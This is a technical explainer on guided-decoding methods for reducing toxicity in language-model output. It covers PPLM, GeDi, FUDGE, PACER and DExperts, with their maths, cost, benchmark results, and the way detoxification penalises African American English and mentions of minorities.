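PPLM's classifier is tiny, but its gradient has to go back through the base model's layers to reach the keys and values, so every update needs a forward and a backward pass through the base model. Ten updates take at least twenty passes for a token that would normally take one. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Krause and colleagues timed PPLM at 3.1 seconds per token, which would be about a minute for a twenty-token reply. This was about 50 times as long as unguided generation and more than 30 times as long as GeDi.

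That time is far below the 148.5 seconds per token reported for DialoGPT, a smaller model, and differences in hardware and settings may not explain the whole gap. Both are too slow for chat. Each of those passes takes more compute with a larger base model, and shrinking the classifier saves almost none of it. A guide that runs as a separate model avoids this problem because its own compute stays the same when the base model grows.

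PPLM also needs access to the base model's internals. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) lists the need for gradients among the restrictions of earlier methods. People who can use a chatbot only through a company's online interface can't compute these gradients. Later steering methods are lighter. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes one, Inference-Time Intervention, which finds a useful direction in the model's internal activity and adds a controlled offset along it during generation.

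PPLM still takes little compute to set up and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Its sentiment classifier has 1,025 parameters per class, and developers can swap classifiers, combine several or switch them off. Smith and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier in 0.4 hours, while fine-tuning the whole model with control tokens took 10.5 hours on the same number of processors. Training a classifier isn't always faster, though. The one for 217 styles took 13.5 hours, compared with 9.6 for control tokens, although it used much less memory. Each new base model also needs a newly trained classifier, because the classifier works on a particular model's internal states.

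## GeDi: two small language models that act as a classifier

GeDi scores every candidate token for toxicity without changing the base model's internal state, which avoids most of the computation that made PPLM too slow for chat. Krause and colleagues developed it at Salesforce Research. The name, pronounced "Jedi", is short for "generative discriminator". A discriminator is a classifier, and this one is generative because it is a language model. It classifies a text by comparing how probable the text would be as clean writing and as toxic writing.

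The guide is a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. Krause and colleagues used it to steer GPT-2 XL and, in the version published in 2021, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From token probabilities to a class probability

The guide learns from Jigsaw's collection of online comments, half of them labelled toxic and half non-toxic. In training, the control code "clean" comes before each non-toxic comment and "dirty" before each toxic one. The guide learns to predict the next token of a comment given its code, so one trained model can serve as both the non-toxic and the toxic language model.

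Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classifier:

P(clean | text) = P(text | clean) / [P(text | clean) + P(text | toxic)]

Here "text" is the prefix plus one candidate for the next token. The two classes have equal prior probabilities because the training data was evenly split, so the priors cancel. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so at each step the program only has to multiply the running product for each code by the newest token's probability.

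Suppose the prefix is neutral, meaning that it is equally probable under both codes. It then cancels too, and only the candidate token counts:

| Next token | Probability under "clean" | Probability under "toxic" | P(clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.42 ≈ 0.05 |
| friend | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71 |
| person | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 |

"Person" scores 0.50 because it is equally common in both kinds of comment. Canceling out what the two kinds of text share also keeps the guide's training material out of the generated text. Krause and colleagues trained another guide on film reviews to control sentiment. When that model continued book chapters by itself, people thought 61% of the continuations resembled film reviews. When it steered GPT-2 XL, under 5% did, since a word like "cinematic" is common in good and bad reviews alike.

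### Why two passes are enough

An ordinary left-to-right classifier has to score each candidate token in a separate forward pass, so with GPT-2's vocabulary it needs about 50,000 passes for each token of the reply.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a single pass. GeDi therefore needs only two passes, one with the "clean" code and one with the "toxic" code, and they can run in parallel. Combining the two lists of probabilities with Bayes' rule is simple arithmetic. An ordinary classifier of the same size would need about 25,000 times as much computation.

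Another option is to make the ordinary classifier small enough that running it 50,000 times is practical. Krause and colleagues tried this with an LSTM, an older and lighter kind of network. It ran slightly slower than GeDi, used more memory and steered less well. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, an automatic classifier flagged 18% of the LSTM-guided texts as toxic, compared with 8% of the GeDi-guided ones.

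### Correcting for length

Bayes' rule in this simple form fails on long texts. In an example from Krause and colleagues, a sentiment guide scores the text "It was amazing, I loved it!", and each token is on average about 1.6 times as probable under the "positive" code as under the "negative" one. If that continued for 50 tokens, the odds in favour of "positive" would be about 70 billion to one. After a next token 20 times as probable under "negative", the odds would still be more than 3 billion to one. Every candidate would score almost exactly 1, so the guide could not distinguish between them.

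GeDi fixes this by raising each text probability to the power 1/t, where t is the number of tokens so far:

P(clean | x_1…x_t) = P(x_1…x_t | clean)^(1/t) / [P(x_1…x_t | clean)^(1/t) + P(x_1…x_t | toxic)^(1/t)]

This compares the average probability per token, so the example sentence scores about 0.62 however long it gets. But the new token counts for only 1/t of the average, so the candidates' scores move closer together. The next table applies the formula to "idiot" and "friend" after a neutral prefix. Its last column shows how far the guide shifts the odds towards "friend" at a guide strength of 30, the setting Krause and colleagues used to detoxify GPT-2 XL.

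| Position of the token | P(clean) for "idiot" | P(clean) for "friend" | Shift in odds at strength 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | about 10³⁵ |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.52 | about 480 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.8 |

The squeezed scores probably explain why GeDi needs a strength of 30 while Director worked best at 5. They also make a fixed strength overwhelming at the start of a text but weak a hundred tokens later, at least after a neutral prefix.

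### Weighting and filtering

GeDi uses the scores in two ways. It first computes a weighted posterior, the usual product of the base model's probabilities and the guide's scores raised to the guide strength. It then filters the tokens. It ranks the vocabulary by clean probability and, starting with the cleanest token, adds up the weighted posterior until the total reaches 1 − ρ. It keeps the tokens it has counted, sets the others to zero and rescales. For detoxification ρ was 0.8, so GeDi stopped as soon as the cleanest tokens held 20% of the probability.

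GeDi's filter removes even a likely insult if enough cleaner tokens are available. Nucleus sampling has a similar cut-off but can keep that insult because it ranks tokens by likelihood. GeDi's filter should also remain more reliable in long texts, because the 1/t exponent brings the scores closer together without changing their order.

Krause and colleagues tested weighting and filtering separately on the 100 provocative prompts, retuning each version to keep the perplexity of the text about the same. The automatic classifier flagged 8% of the texts generated with both, 13% with weighting alone and 24% with filtering alone. With 100 texts per version, the gap between 8% and 13% could easily be chance, so the evidence for adding the filter is weak.

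### Training the guide

In the preprint, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on a mixture of two losses:

L = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

The generative loss L_g is the usual language-model loss, the average of −log P(token | earlier tokens, correct code). It falls as the guide gets better at predicting comments of each kind. The discriminative loss L_d is the average of −log P(correct code | whole comment), and it falls as the guide gets better at telling the two kinds apart. The program computes P(correct code | whole comment) from the guide's own token probabilities using the length-corrected Bayes' rule.

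L_d directly trains the guide to use the code. Without it, a guide can predict comments well while barely using the code, since most words in a toxic comment are ordinary. Krause and colleagues found that adding L_d made the guide a more accurate classifier but a worse predictor of text. They kept L_g in the mixture because they thought it gave better calibrated token probabilities, which guided decoding depends on.

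The mixture helped most with news topics. A classifier found the requested topic in 74% of texts when λ was 0.8, compared with 61% when the guide trained on L_g alone. The mixture made little difference for toxicity, and the guides in the published version used only L_g. Training a guide took less than a day on a single graphics processor.

### Speed

Krause and colleagues timed each method on texts of 256 tokens, using the same type of processor throughout:

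| System | Seconds per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 0.060 |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 0.095 |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | 3.116 |

At these speeds, a twenty-token reply would take 1.9 seconds with GeDi, 58% longer than the 1.2 seconds it would take without a guide. The same guide would increase generation time by a far smaller percentage for a model as large as GPT-3.

GeDi adds proportionally more time when the base model is smaller. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists GeDi as taking two to three times as long as the base model alone in experiments with GPT-2 Large, which is about half the size of GPT-2 XL. The paper's own method adds only 14%. It replaces the second language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of sequences, and gives it the internal state that the base model has already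 computed.

### The detoxification experiments

For the preprint, Krause and colleagues excerpted prompts from toxic Jigsaw comments and kept those that a separate classifier classified with less confidence. People rated 100 texts per system for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4.

| System | Toxicity | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.45 | 3.23 |
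| With GeDi, mixed loss (λ = 0.6) | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| With GeDi, generative loss only | 1.13 | 3.25 |

Both guides reduced toxicity significantly, and neither made the writing worse. But the prompts came from the same collection as the guide's training data, which may have made the test easier.

The published version took its prompts from RealToxicityPrompts instead. Krause and colleagues wanted prompts that seem harmless but lead to toxic text, so they generated 32 continuations of each candidate with GPT-2 XL and kept the 100 prompts whose continuations were most toxic. The systems then continued these prompts using either nucleus sampling or greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Three people judged each resulting text, and the majority decided whether it was toxic.

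| System | Decoding | Toxic texts | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Sampling | 49% | 4.10 |
| With PPLM | Sampling | 30% | 4.19 |
| With GeDi | Sampling | 16% | 4.07 |
| GPT-2 XL | Greedy | 60% | 4.32 |
| With PPLM | Greedy | 28% | 4.41 |
| With GeDi | Greedy | 27% | 4.47 |
| GPT-3 | Greedy | 57% | 4.32 |
| With GeDi | Greedy | 21% | 4.23 |

GeDi cut toxicity by more than half in every setting, with p-values below 0.001. It reduced toxicity more than PPLM did under sampling (p = 0.02) but not under greedy decoding, so its clearest advantage over PPLM is speed. Fluency did not fall significantly in any setting, and it rose when GPT-2 XL used greedy decoding.

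Fluency ratings don't measure whether a text is a sensible continuation. After the words "You should just kill", unguided GPT-2's next word was "yourself". In the example that Krause and colleagues published, the guided model continued with "this one", followed by instructions for keeping track of football rosters in Excel, which is harmless and grammatical but makes little sense as a continuation.

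The same study used Perspective to automatically score ten sampled continuations of each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-2 XL produced at least one toxic continuation for 25% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 15% for PPLM and 4% for GeDi. After toxic prompts, which are closer to what a chatbot gets from an abusive user, GeDi made little difference by this measure, as the figures were 98%, 94% and 89%.

The results after toxic prompts may overstate how toxic the continuations were. Gehman and colleagues got a lower figure for GPT-2, 88%, from 25 continuations per prompt, even though sampling more continuations should raise the figure. Some of the difference could come from the larger model, a change in Perspective, or scoring each continuation together with its prompt. In that last case, a toxic prompt would raise every system's toxicity score regardless of the continuation.

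GeDi's benefit seems to come from contrasting the guide's predictions under the two codes, rather than from its "clean" predictions alone. When the guide generated text greedily with the "clean" code and no base model, its text was toxic after 10% of the non-toxic prompts, compared with 5% for GPT-2 XL alone and 1% for GPT-2 XL with GeDi. The guide is also a weaker language model than GPT-2 XL, which may also explain some of the difference.

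### Limits on where GeDi can be used

GeDi needs only the base model's next-token probabilities, so it can steer models that PPLM cannot, such as GPT-3. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens. Krause and colleagues treated all other tokens as impossible and raised the guide strength to 90 to compensate for having fewer tokens to choose from. They had to send the whole text back to OpenAI after every token. GeDi would not work with an interface that returns only finished text.

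The guide and the base model must also share a vocabulary, because GeDi multiplies their probabilities token by token. One guide could serve both GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 because those models split text the same way. A base model from another developer would normally need a new guide. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, a unit all models share. They steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using the difference between two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, only one of which was tuned to follow instructions. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 55% to 77%. They did not test toxicity, and generating text byte by byte is slower.

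GeDi's guide model also takes up memory. It adds 23% to the parameters of GPT-2 XL and 0.2% to those of GPT-3, so the extra memory matters mainly for small chatbots.

The guide strength needs tuning for each task, and Krause and colleagues used values from 30 to 150. *Air-Decoding* (2023) describes an "attribute collapse" in methods of this kind, where fluency drops rapidly once the strength passes a critical value.

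Krause and colleagues designed GeDi for open-ended text and trained its guide on single comments. None of the GeDi experiments involved a conversation. *FAST* (2022) adapted GeDi to text that responds to a given context. One version gives the context only to the base model, and a second also gives it to the guide. A chatbot would need the second version, plus training data of labelled replies from conversations.

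## FUDGE and PACER: classifiers that predict how an unfinished reply will turn out

GeDi runs two extra language-model passes for every token because its classifier is a language model. FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, uses an ordinary classifier instead and limits the computation by scoring only the 200 most probable next tokens. Yang and Klein developed FUDGE at the University of California, Berkeley.

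The classifier reads the prefix plus one candidate token and estimates the probability that the *finished* text will have the wanted attribute. "You are" contains nothing offensive, but in a hostile conversation it often leads to an insult, so a classifier that looks ahead can steer the reply away before the insult begins. Looking ahead also helps with tasks that need planning. In one poetry experiment, a line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the guided model could have written "clear" next, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

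### Copying a text's label to its prefixes

The training data starts as finished texts with labels. Every prefix of a text then becomes a separate example with the label of the whole text. Two short comments would give these examples:

| Prefix | Label from "You are a complete idiot" | Label from "You are a good friend" |
|---|---|---|
| You | toxic | safe |
| You are | toxic | safe |
| You are a | toxic | safe |
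| You are a complete | toxic | n/a |
| You are a complete idiot | toxic | n/a |
| You are a good | n/a | safe |
| You are a good friend | n/a | safe |

Some texts that begin with "You are a" are labeled safe and others toxic. These conflicting labels are harmless because the classifier's loss over many texts is lowest when it predicts the share of these texts that turn out safe, which is the estimate needed to guide decoding.

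*Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this kind of training on a classifier that identifies which of 427 characters is speaking in a role-playing game. Splitting the lines into prefixes turned 748,000 training examples into 12 million. A classifier trained only on finished lines picked the right character for 86.5% of finished lines and 75.3% of unfinished ones. Training on prefixes lowered the first figure to 84.3% and raised the second to 80.5%.

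*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which discusses using FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language, points out that off-the-shelf classifiers can't predict how an unfinished reply will turn out because they judge finished text. An existing toxicity classifier could still label the finished texts that the training prefixes come from.

### When guided decoding is exact

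Guided decoding can, in principle, sample safe replies without distorting the base model in any other way. Write h(prefix) for the true probability that the base model will finish a reply safely from that point:

h(prefix) = Σ P(continuation | prefix) · P(safe | whole reply)

The sum runs over every possible continuation. With this h as the guide, Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities:

P(x_t | prefix, safe) = P(x_t | prefix) · h(prefix, x_t) / h(prefix)

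To get the probability of a whole reply, multiply these together. Each token's h(prefix, x_t) is the next token's h(prefix), so everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator:

P(reply | safe) = P(reply) · P(safe | reply) / P(safe)

P(safe) is the share of the base model's replies to this conversation that are safe. The result is the distribution one would get by generating whole replies until one was safe, but it takes only one attempt. If 5% of replies were safe, trial and error would take 20 attempts on average.

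*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a short proof of the next-token formula, which mathematicians call a Doob h-transform. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version that holds for any non-negative score on finished text.

In a toy case, the base model starts a reply with "You are" 60% of the time and "You have" 40% of the time. It finishes "You are" with "kind" or "stupid" equally often, and "You have" with "a point" nine times in ten and "no brain" one time in ten. The true h is therefore 0.5 after "You are" and 0.9 after "You have". The last two columns of the table show two departures from the exact method.

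| Reply | Base model | Exact guide | Guide trained on harsher text | True h at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are kind | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| You are stupid | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You have a point | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| You have no brain | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact guide removes both insults and keeps the two safe replies in their original ratio of 5 to 6. A guide that scored only the text so far would also remove the insults, but would write "You are kind" 60% of the time, because both openings look harmless. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves more generally that, for strict rules such as a grammar, checking only whether each next token is allowed gives the right probabilities only if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to an acceptable ending.

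### Training on text the base model did not write

The exactness argument requires the training texts to come from the base model. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that FUDGE-style training has the correct objective when the base model wrote the continuations, and Zhao and colleagues call this condition "crucial". A classifier trained on human text learns how people finish a sentence, which may be quite different from how the base model would finish it.

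Suppose the toy classifier were trained on a forum where 80% of comments that begin "You are" end in an insult. It would score that opening 0.2 instead of 0.5, and "You are kind" would fall from 45% of replies to 25%. If the forum were more polite than the base model, the classifier would intervene too little at the start.

Yang and Klein met this condition in two of their three experiments by training on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2. For the third, they used human-written sentences. Safety researchers often use human text too, because the largest labelled collections consist of comments people wrote. When Arora and colleagues tested FUDGE on reducing toxicity, they trained its classifier on Wikipedia comments and data from earlier dialogue-safety studies, rather than on new replies from the chatbot they were guiding.

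Even with the right texts, h is hard to learn, because a GPT-2 text with ten tokens left has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations and each training text contains only one of them. Mudgal and colleagues found that a FUDGE-style classifier's predictions of reply length were much noisier than those of their alternative, a learned value function.

In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) approximate the base model once with a hidden Markov model instead of training a classifier on prefixes. The hidden Markov model is simple enough to allow an exact sum over all its continuations. Their classifier scores finished text by multiplying one weight per token. The method adds about 10% to generation time, but the quality of its predictions is limited by how closely the hidden Markov model matches the base model.

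### Changing the guide strength

A guide strength above 1 also makes the guidance inexact, even with a perfect classifier. In the toy case, strength 5 cuts "You are kind" from 45% of replies to 7%. The exact guide had already removed every insult, so the extra strength doesn't improve safety and only makes the model avoid an opening that could have led to one.

At each step, decoders take the average of P(safe | reply) over all continuations and raise it to the power γ, the strength. To produce the distribution P(reply) · P(safe | reply)^γ, rescaled to sum to 1, the guide would have to be the average of P(safe | reply)^γ instead. In general, the two averages agree only at strength 1, so other strengths produce a different distribution.

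The same problem affects diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove for two simple kinds of data that guided diffusion models don't sample from the intended distribution either. They also show that if the model's estimates contain any error, strong enough guidance produces samples unlike any real data.

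Higher strengths can still be useful in practice, because real classifiers don't give every insult a score of zero.

### Scoring only 200 candidates

At each step, FUDGE scores 200 tokens, about 0.4% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and gives the rest a probability of zero. Each token generated therefore takes one pass of the base model and 200 classifier evaluations. This is practical because Yang and Klein's classifiers were small LSTMs. Each of their experiments took at most 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while PPLM needed a few hours for one of the same experiments.

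The pruning did little harm in the test of topic control, which measured the number of distinct topic-related words in each text, excluding words the guide directly promoted. The average was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

Toxicity may be harder, because nearly all of the most probable tokens after an abusive message could be hostile. Arora and colleagues used a much larger classifier, a 300-million-parameter transformer, so they could score only ten candidates per step. Having so few candidates may be one reason their version of FUDGE raised the share of safe replies by only two percentage points. It also took nearly nine times as long as the unguided chatbot.

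The exactness argument also depends on plain sampling from the adjusted probabilities. Yang and Klein sampled from only the top ten tokens in two experiments and always took the most probable token in the third. Chatbots that use beam search depart further from plain sampling.

### The poetry, topic and formality experiments

Yang and Klein did not test FUDGE on toxicity. They mention detoxification only as a possible use of controlled generation.

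Yang and Klein first tested FUDGE on completing rhyming couplets. They gave it the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and the second line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence on the tenth syllable. They trained a separate classifier for each requirement and added the classifiers' log-probabilities to the base model's. FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for PPLM and plain GPT-2. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejected loose rhymes and old pronunciations. FUDGE's lines were somewhat less grammatical than plain GPT-2's.

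For topic control, each method generated 420 texts on seven topics. Human judges rated 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and found FUDGE's slightly more fluent. PPLM ran without its usual reranking. A cruder method that raised the probability of listed topic words at every step often repeated those words, and it scored 2.50 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

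Although Yang and Klein left the guide strength at 1 elsewhere, the topic task had a similar setting, the number of topic words the guide steers the text to include. Raising this number from 2 to 8 increased the average count of related topic words from 0.49 to 0.76, but also raised perplexity from 39 to 57.

The third task was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. With a translation model already fine-tuned on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 without making the translations less accurate. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate model raised the score to 0.97 but lost much of the meaning. The formality classifier, the one trained on human text, had a modest effect, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the training data.

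### PACER: checking a few tokens and reranking at the end

PACER (Partial And Complete Efficient Re-ranking) is similar to FUDGE but takes less computation. Shuster and colleagues built it at Facebook AI Research to stop chatbots from taking on the identity of the person they are talking to. They worked with LIGHT, a text-based fantasy role-playing game. In one conversation, a model playing a guest told a thief, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!" A 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot made this mistake in 6.45% of its messages, affecting about a third of conversations.

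PACER intervenes during beam search to give a reranker better candidates. At a small share of token positions, such as 5%, it rescores the ten most probable next tokens for each unfinished reply, using a classifier trained on prefixes. Once the replies are complete, it reranks them with the same classifier. The table shows how often that classifier attributed the chosen reply to the right character.

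| Method | Positions scored | Replies in character | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | none | 88.4% | 1.0 |
| Final reranking only | none | 93.0% | 1.1 |
| Token scoring only | 5% | 88.6% | 1.3 |
| Token scoring only | 100% | 93.6% | 11.2 |
| PACER | 5% | 93.3% | 1.2 |
| PACER | 33% | 94.6% | 3.8 |
| PACER | 100% | 96.3% | 11.5 |

When the classifier scores only 5% of positions, nearly all of the improvement comes from the final reranking. Scoring every position helps more, but generation then takes more than eleven times as much computation. The reported results are also biased, as Shuster and colleagues acknowledge, because the classifier used to evaluate the replies also chose them.

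They therefore had people hold 100 conversations with each system and mark its mistakes. They tested two versions of BlenderBot, one that could read 128 tokens of context and one that could read 1,024.

| System | Mistaken identity, short context | Mistaken identity, long context | Problem-free replies, short context | Problem-free replies, long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 6.5% | 7.4% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
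| With final reranking | 5.6% | 4.8% | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| With PACER | 4.3% | 7.1% | 73.9% | 79.3% |

PACER made fewer identity mistakes than plain reranking with the short context but more with the long one, and it produced fewer problem-free replies with both. The human evaluation results therefore give little reason to add token scoring to a reranker. PACER also did slightly worse than plain reranking in Arora and colleagues' toxicity test.

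PACER's low-compute setting is probably a poor fit for avoiding toxicity, because it checks only 5% of positions and an insult can be a single token. A twenty-token reply gets about one check before the final reranking.

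## Independent tests of guided decoding and its effect on minority dialects

The PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE papers each used different prompts, which makes their results hard to compare. Other researchers later ran several methods on the same prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts. Guided decoding usually lowered toxicity scores in these tests, but PPLM had no clear advantage over simpler methods. The guided models also became much worse at African American English and at text that mentions minorities, because their classifiers treat both as signs of toxicity.

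### PPLM on shared prompts

Gehman and colleagues compared PPLM with further training on non-toxic text, which changes the model's weights once and doesn't slow down generation. They continued GPT-2's training on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about 150,000 documents. They also tried banning a list of swearwords.

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind later tested PPLM on their own 1.4-billion-parameter model. They compared it with a reranker that draws up to four continuations and stops when a separate classifier scores one below 0.01. If none does, it returns the lowest-scoring one. The team included PPLM's lead author, Dathathri, so it had no obvious reason to make PPLM look bad.

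The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, according to Perspective.

| System | Continuations per prompt | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 25 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-2 with banned words | 25 | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-2 with further training | 25 | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 10 | 49% | 17% |
| DeepMind model alone | 25 | 87% | 44% |
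| DeepMind model with PPLM | 25 | 76% | 25% |
| DeepMind model with reranker | 25 | 31% | 5% |

PPLM has the best GPT-2 scores, but it was tested on 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, its scores of 17% and 49% would rise to 37% and 81% with 25. Those are upper limits, because a few risky prompts account for much of the toxicity. Its figures at 25 continuations could therefore be better or worse than the 23% and 59% for further training. PPLM also sampled from only the ten most probable tokens, while the other systems used nucleus sampling.

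DeepMind's comparison used 25 continuations throughout, and the reranker scored much better than PPLM. Both methods used classifiers trained on comments released by Jigsaw, which also runs Perspective, so neither had an obvious advantage in the scoring. The reranker needs at most four ordinary generations per continuation, while PPLM made 15 updates for every token. In the GPT-2 experiment, PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for the model alone.

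### DExperts: steering with the difference between two models

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared PPLM, GeDi and further training with their own new method. None of them had worked on PPLM or GeDi, but two had helped develop the further-training method. They also wanted to show that their new method was better, so they were not neutral.

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", steers a base model with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. The "expert" learns from 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. The "anti-expert" learns from 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step both models predict the next token, and the decoder combines their predictions with the base model's:

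P(x_t) ∝ P_base(x_t | prefix) · [P_expert(x_t | prefix) / P_anti(x_t | prefix)]^α

The exponent α is the guide strength, which was 2 for detoxification. In the toy example used for GeDi, "idiot" had a probability of 0.02 in clean comments and 0.40 in toxic ones. The ratio is 1/20, so DExperts divides the base model's probability by 400. "Friend" has a ratio of 2.5, so its probability is multiplied by 6.25, while "person" has a ratio of 1 and is multiplied by 1. If the base model gave the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they end up at 0.0006, 0.90 and 0.10 after rescaling to sum to 1.

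GeDi scores the whole text so far, while DExperts uses only the ratio for the next token, so it doesn't need GeDi's correction for length. GeDi's score also levels off at 1 for very clean words, but the ratio can keep growing. DExperts first discards every token that nucleus sampling from the base model would exclude, to avoid promoting a word that makes no sense in context.

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, but used only 1,000 for PPLM because it is slow. Each system generated 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. Diversity here is the number of distinct three-token sequences divided by text length, and higher is better.

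| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Further training | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small guides | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
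| DExperts, medium guides | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| DExperts, large guides | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

DExperts produces much less toxic text than the other methods, and even its smallest guide models, with 124 million parameters each, are enough to beat them. The "anti-expert only" version uses the base model as the expert. Its text is less fluent and less varied, probably because the base model and the anti-expert were trained on different kinds of text, so the ratio of their probabilities also penalises ordinary features of online comments.

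The settings may have favoured DExperts. Liu and colleagues chose its guide strength based on the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. They ran GeDi with the settings its inventors recommended, which include a penalty for repeating words. That penalty makes text less predictable and could account for some of GeDi's high perplexity. They tuned PPLM on only twenty prompts, and it barely reduced toxicity, although it nearly halved the same measure for DeepMind's model. PPLM's weak result in their test probably reflects the tuning more than the method.

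Human judges also preferred DExperts, but less decisively. They compared pairs of continuations of 120 prompts and judged DExperts less toxic more often than any rival. They chose it 10% more often than unguided GPT-2. A single continuation of a harmless prompt is usually harmless, so most pairs leave little room for improvement.

The method also needs little data. After three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text, the guides roughly matched GeDi. This would make it practical to build an anti-expert for what one community considers harmful language.

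*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* later rescored the saved outputs with a newer version of Perspective. The relative standing of PPLM, GeDi and DExperts barely changed, but further training looked better than before. The expected maximum toxicity of a newer method, UDDIA, fell from 0.33 to 0.24 within months of publication, although its outputs were the same. The paper therefore recommends rescoring old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

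DExperts has had mixed results on larger models. *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested DExperts on three models with 6.7 to 7 billion parameters and found that it did poorly on OPT-6.7B and better on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

### False alarms at low toxicity levels

All these rankings depend on Perspective, and after strong detoxification most of its high scores are false alarms. Welbl and colleagues found this by having people rate 300 continuations from each system, deliberately including many with high scores. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation.

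The gap between human and automatic scores was widest when the researchers combined several methods. In one heavily detoxified model, trained only on documents that scored below 0.05, human and Perspective scores no longer rose together for continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. Among those that followed non-toxic prompts, the correlation was −0.33.

Many of the false alarms involved the word "gay". It appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but in 30.2% of those from the heavily detoxified model. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. A sentence recommending a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break" scored 0.80. Once a model no longer produces real insults, avoiding mentions of gay people can lower its score further.

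Perspective also gives higher toxicity scores to African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken mostly by Black Americans. It scored 27.9% of sampled tweets in the dialect above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. When Welbl and colleagues used such tweets as prompts, the standard model produced a toxic continuation for 72% of the African American English prompts and 59% of the others. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. Each group had only 100 samples, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

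### What detoxification did to African American English

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested for effects of detoxification that toxicity scores don't measure. The researchers applied four methods to the 355-million-parameter GPT-2: further training, PPLM, GeDi and a reranker that picks the least toxic of ten continuations. They then measured each altered model's perplexity on human-written tweets.

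The main comparison used pairs of non-toxic tweets, one in African American English and the other a rewrite of it in mainstream English. A third set contained 1,000 non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican".

Perplexity rose on all three sets, partly because the methods had been trained on online comments rather than tweets, but it rose more for minority language. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on mainstream English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

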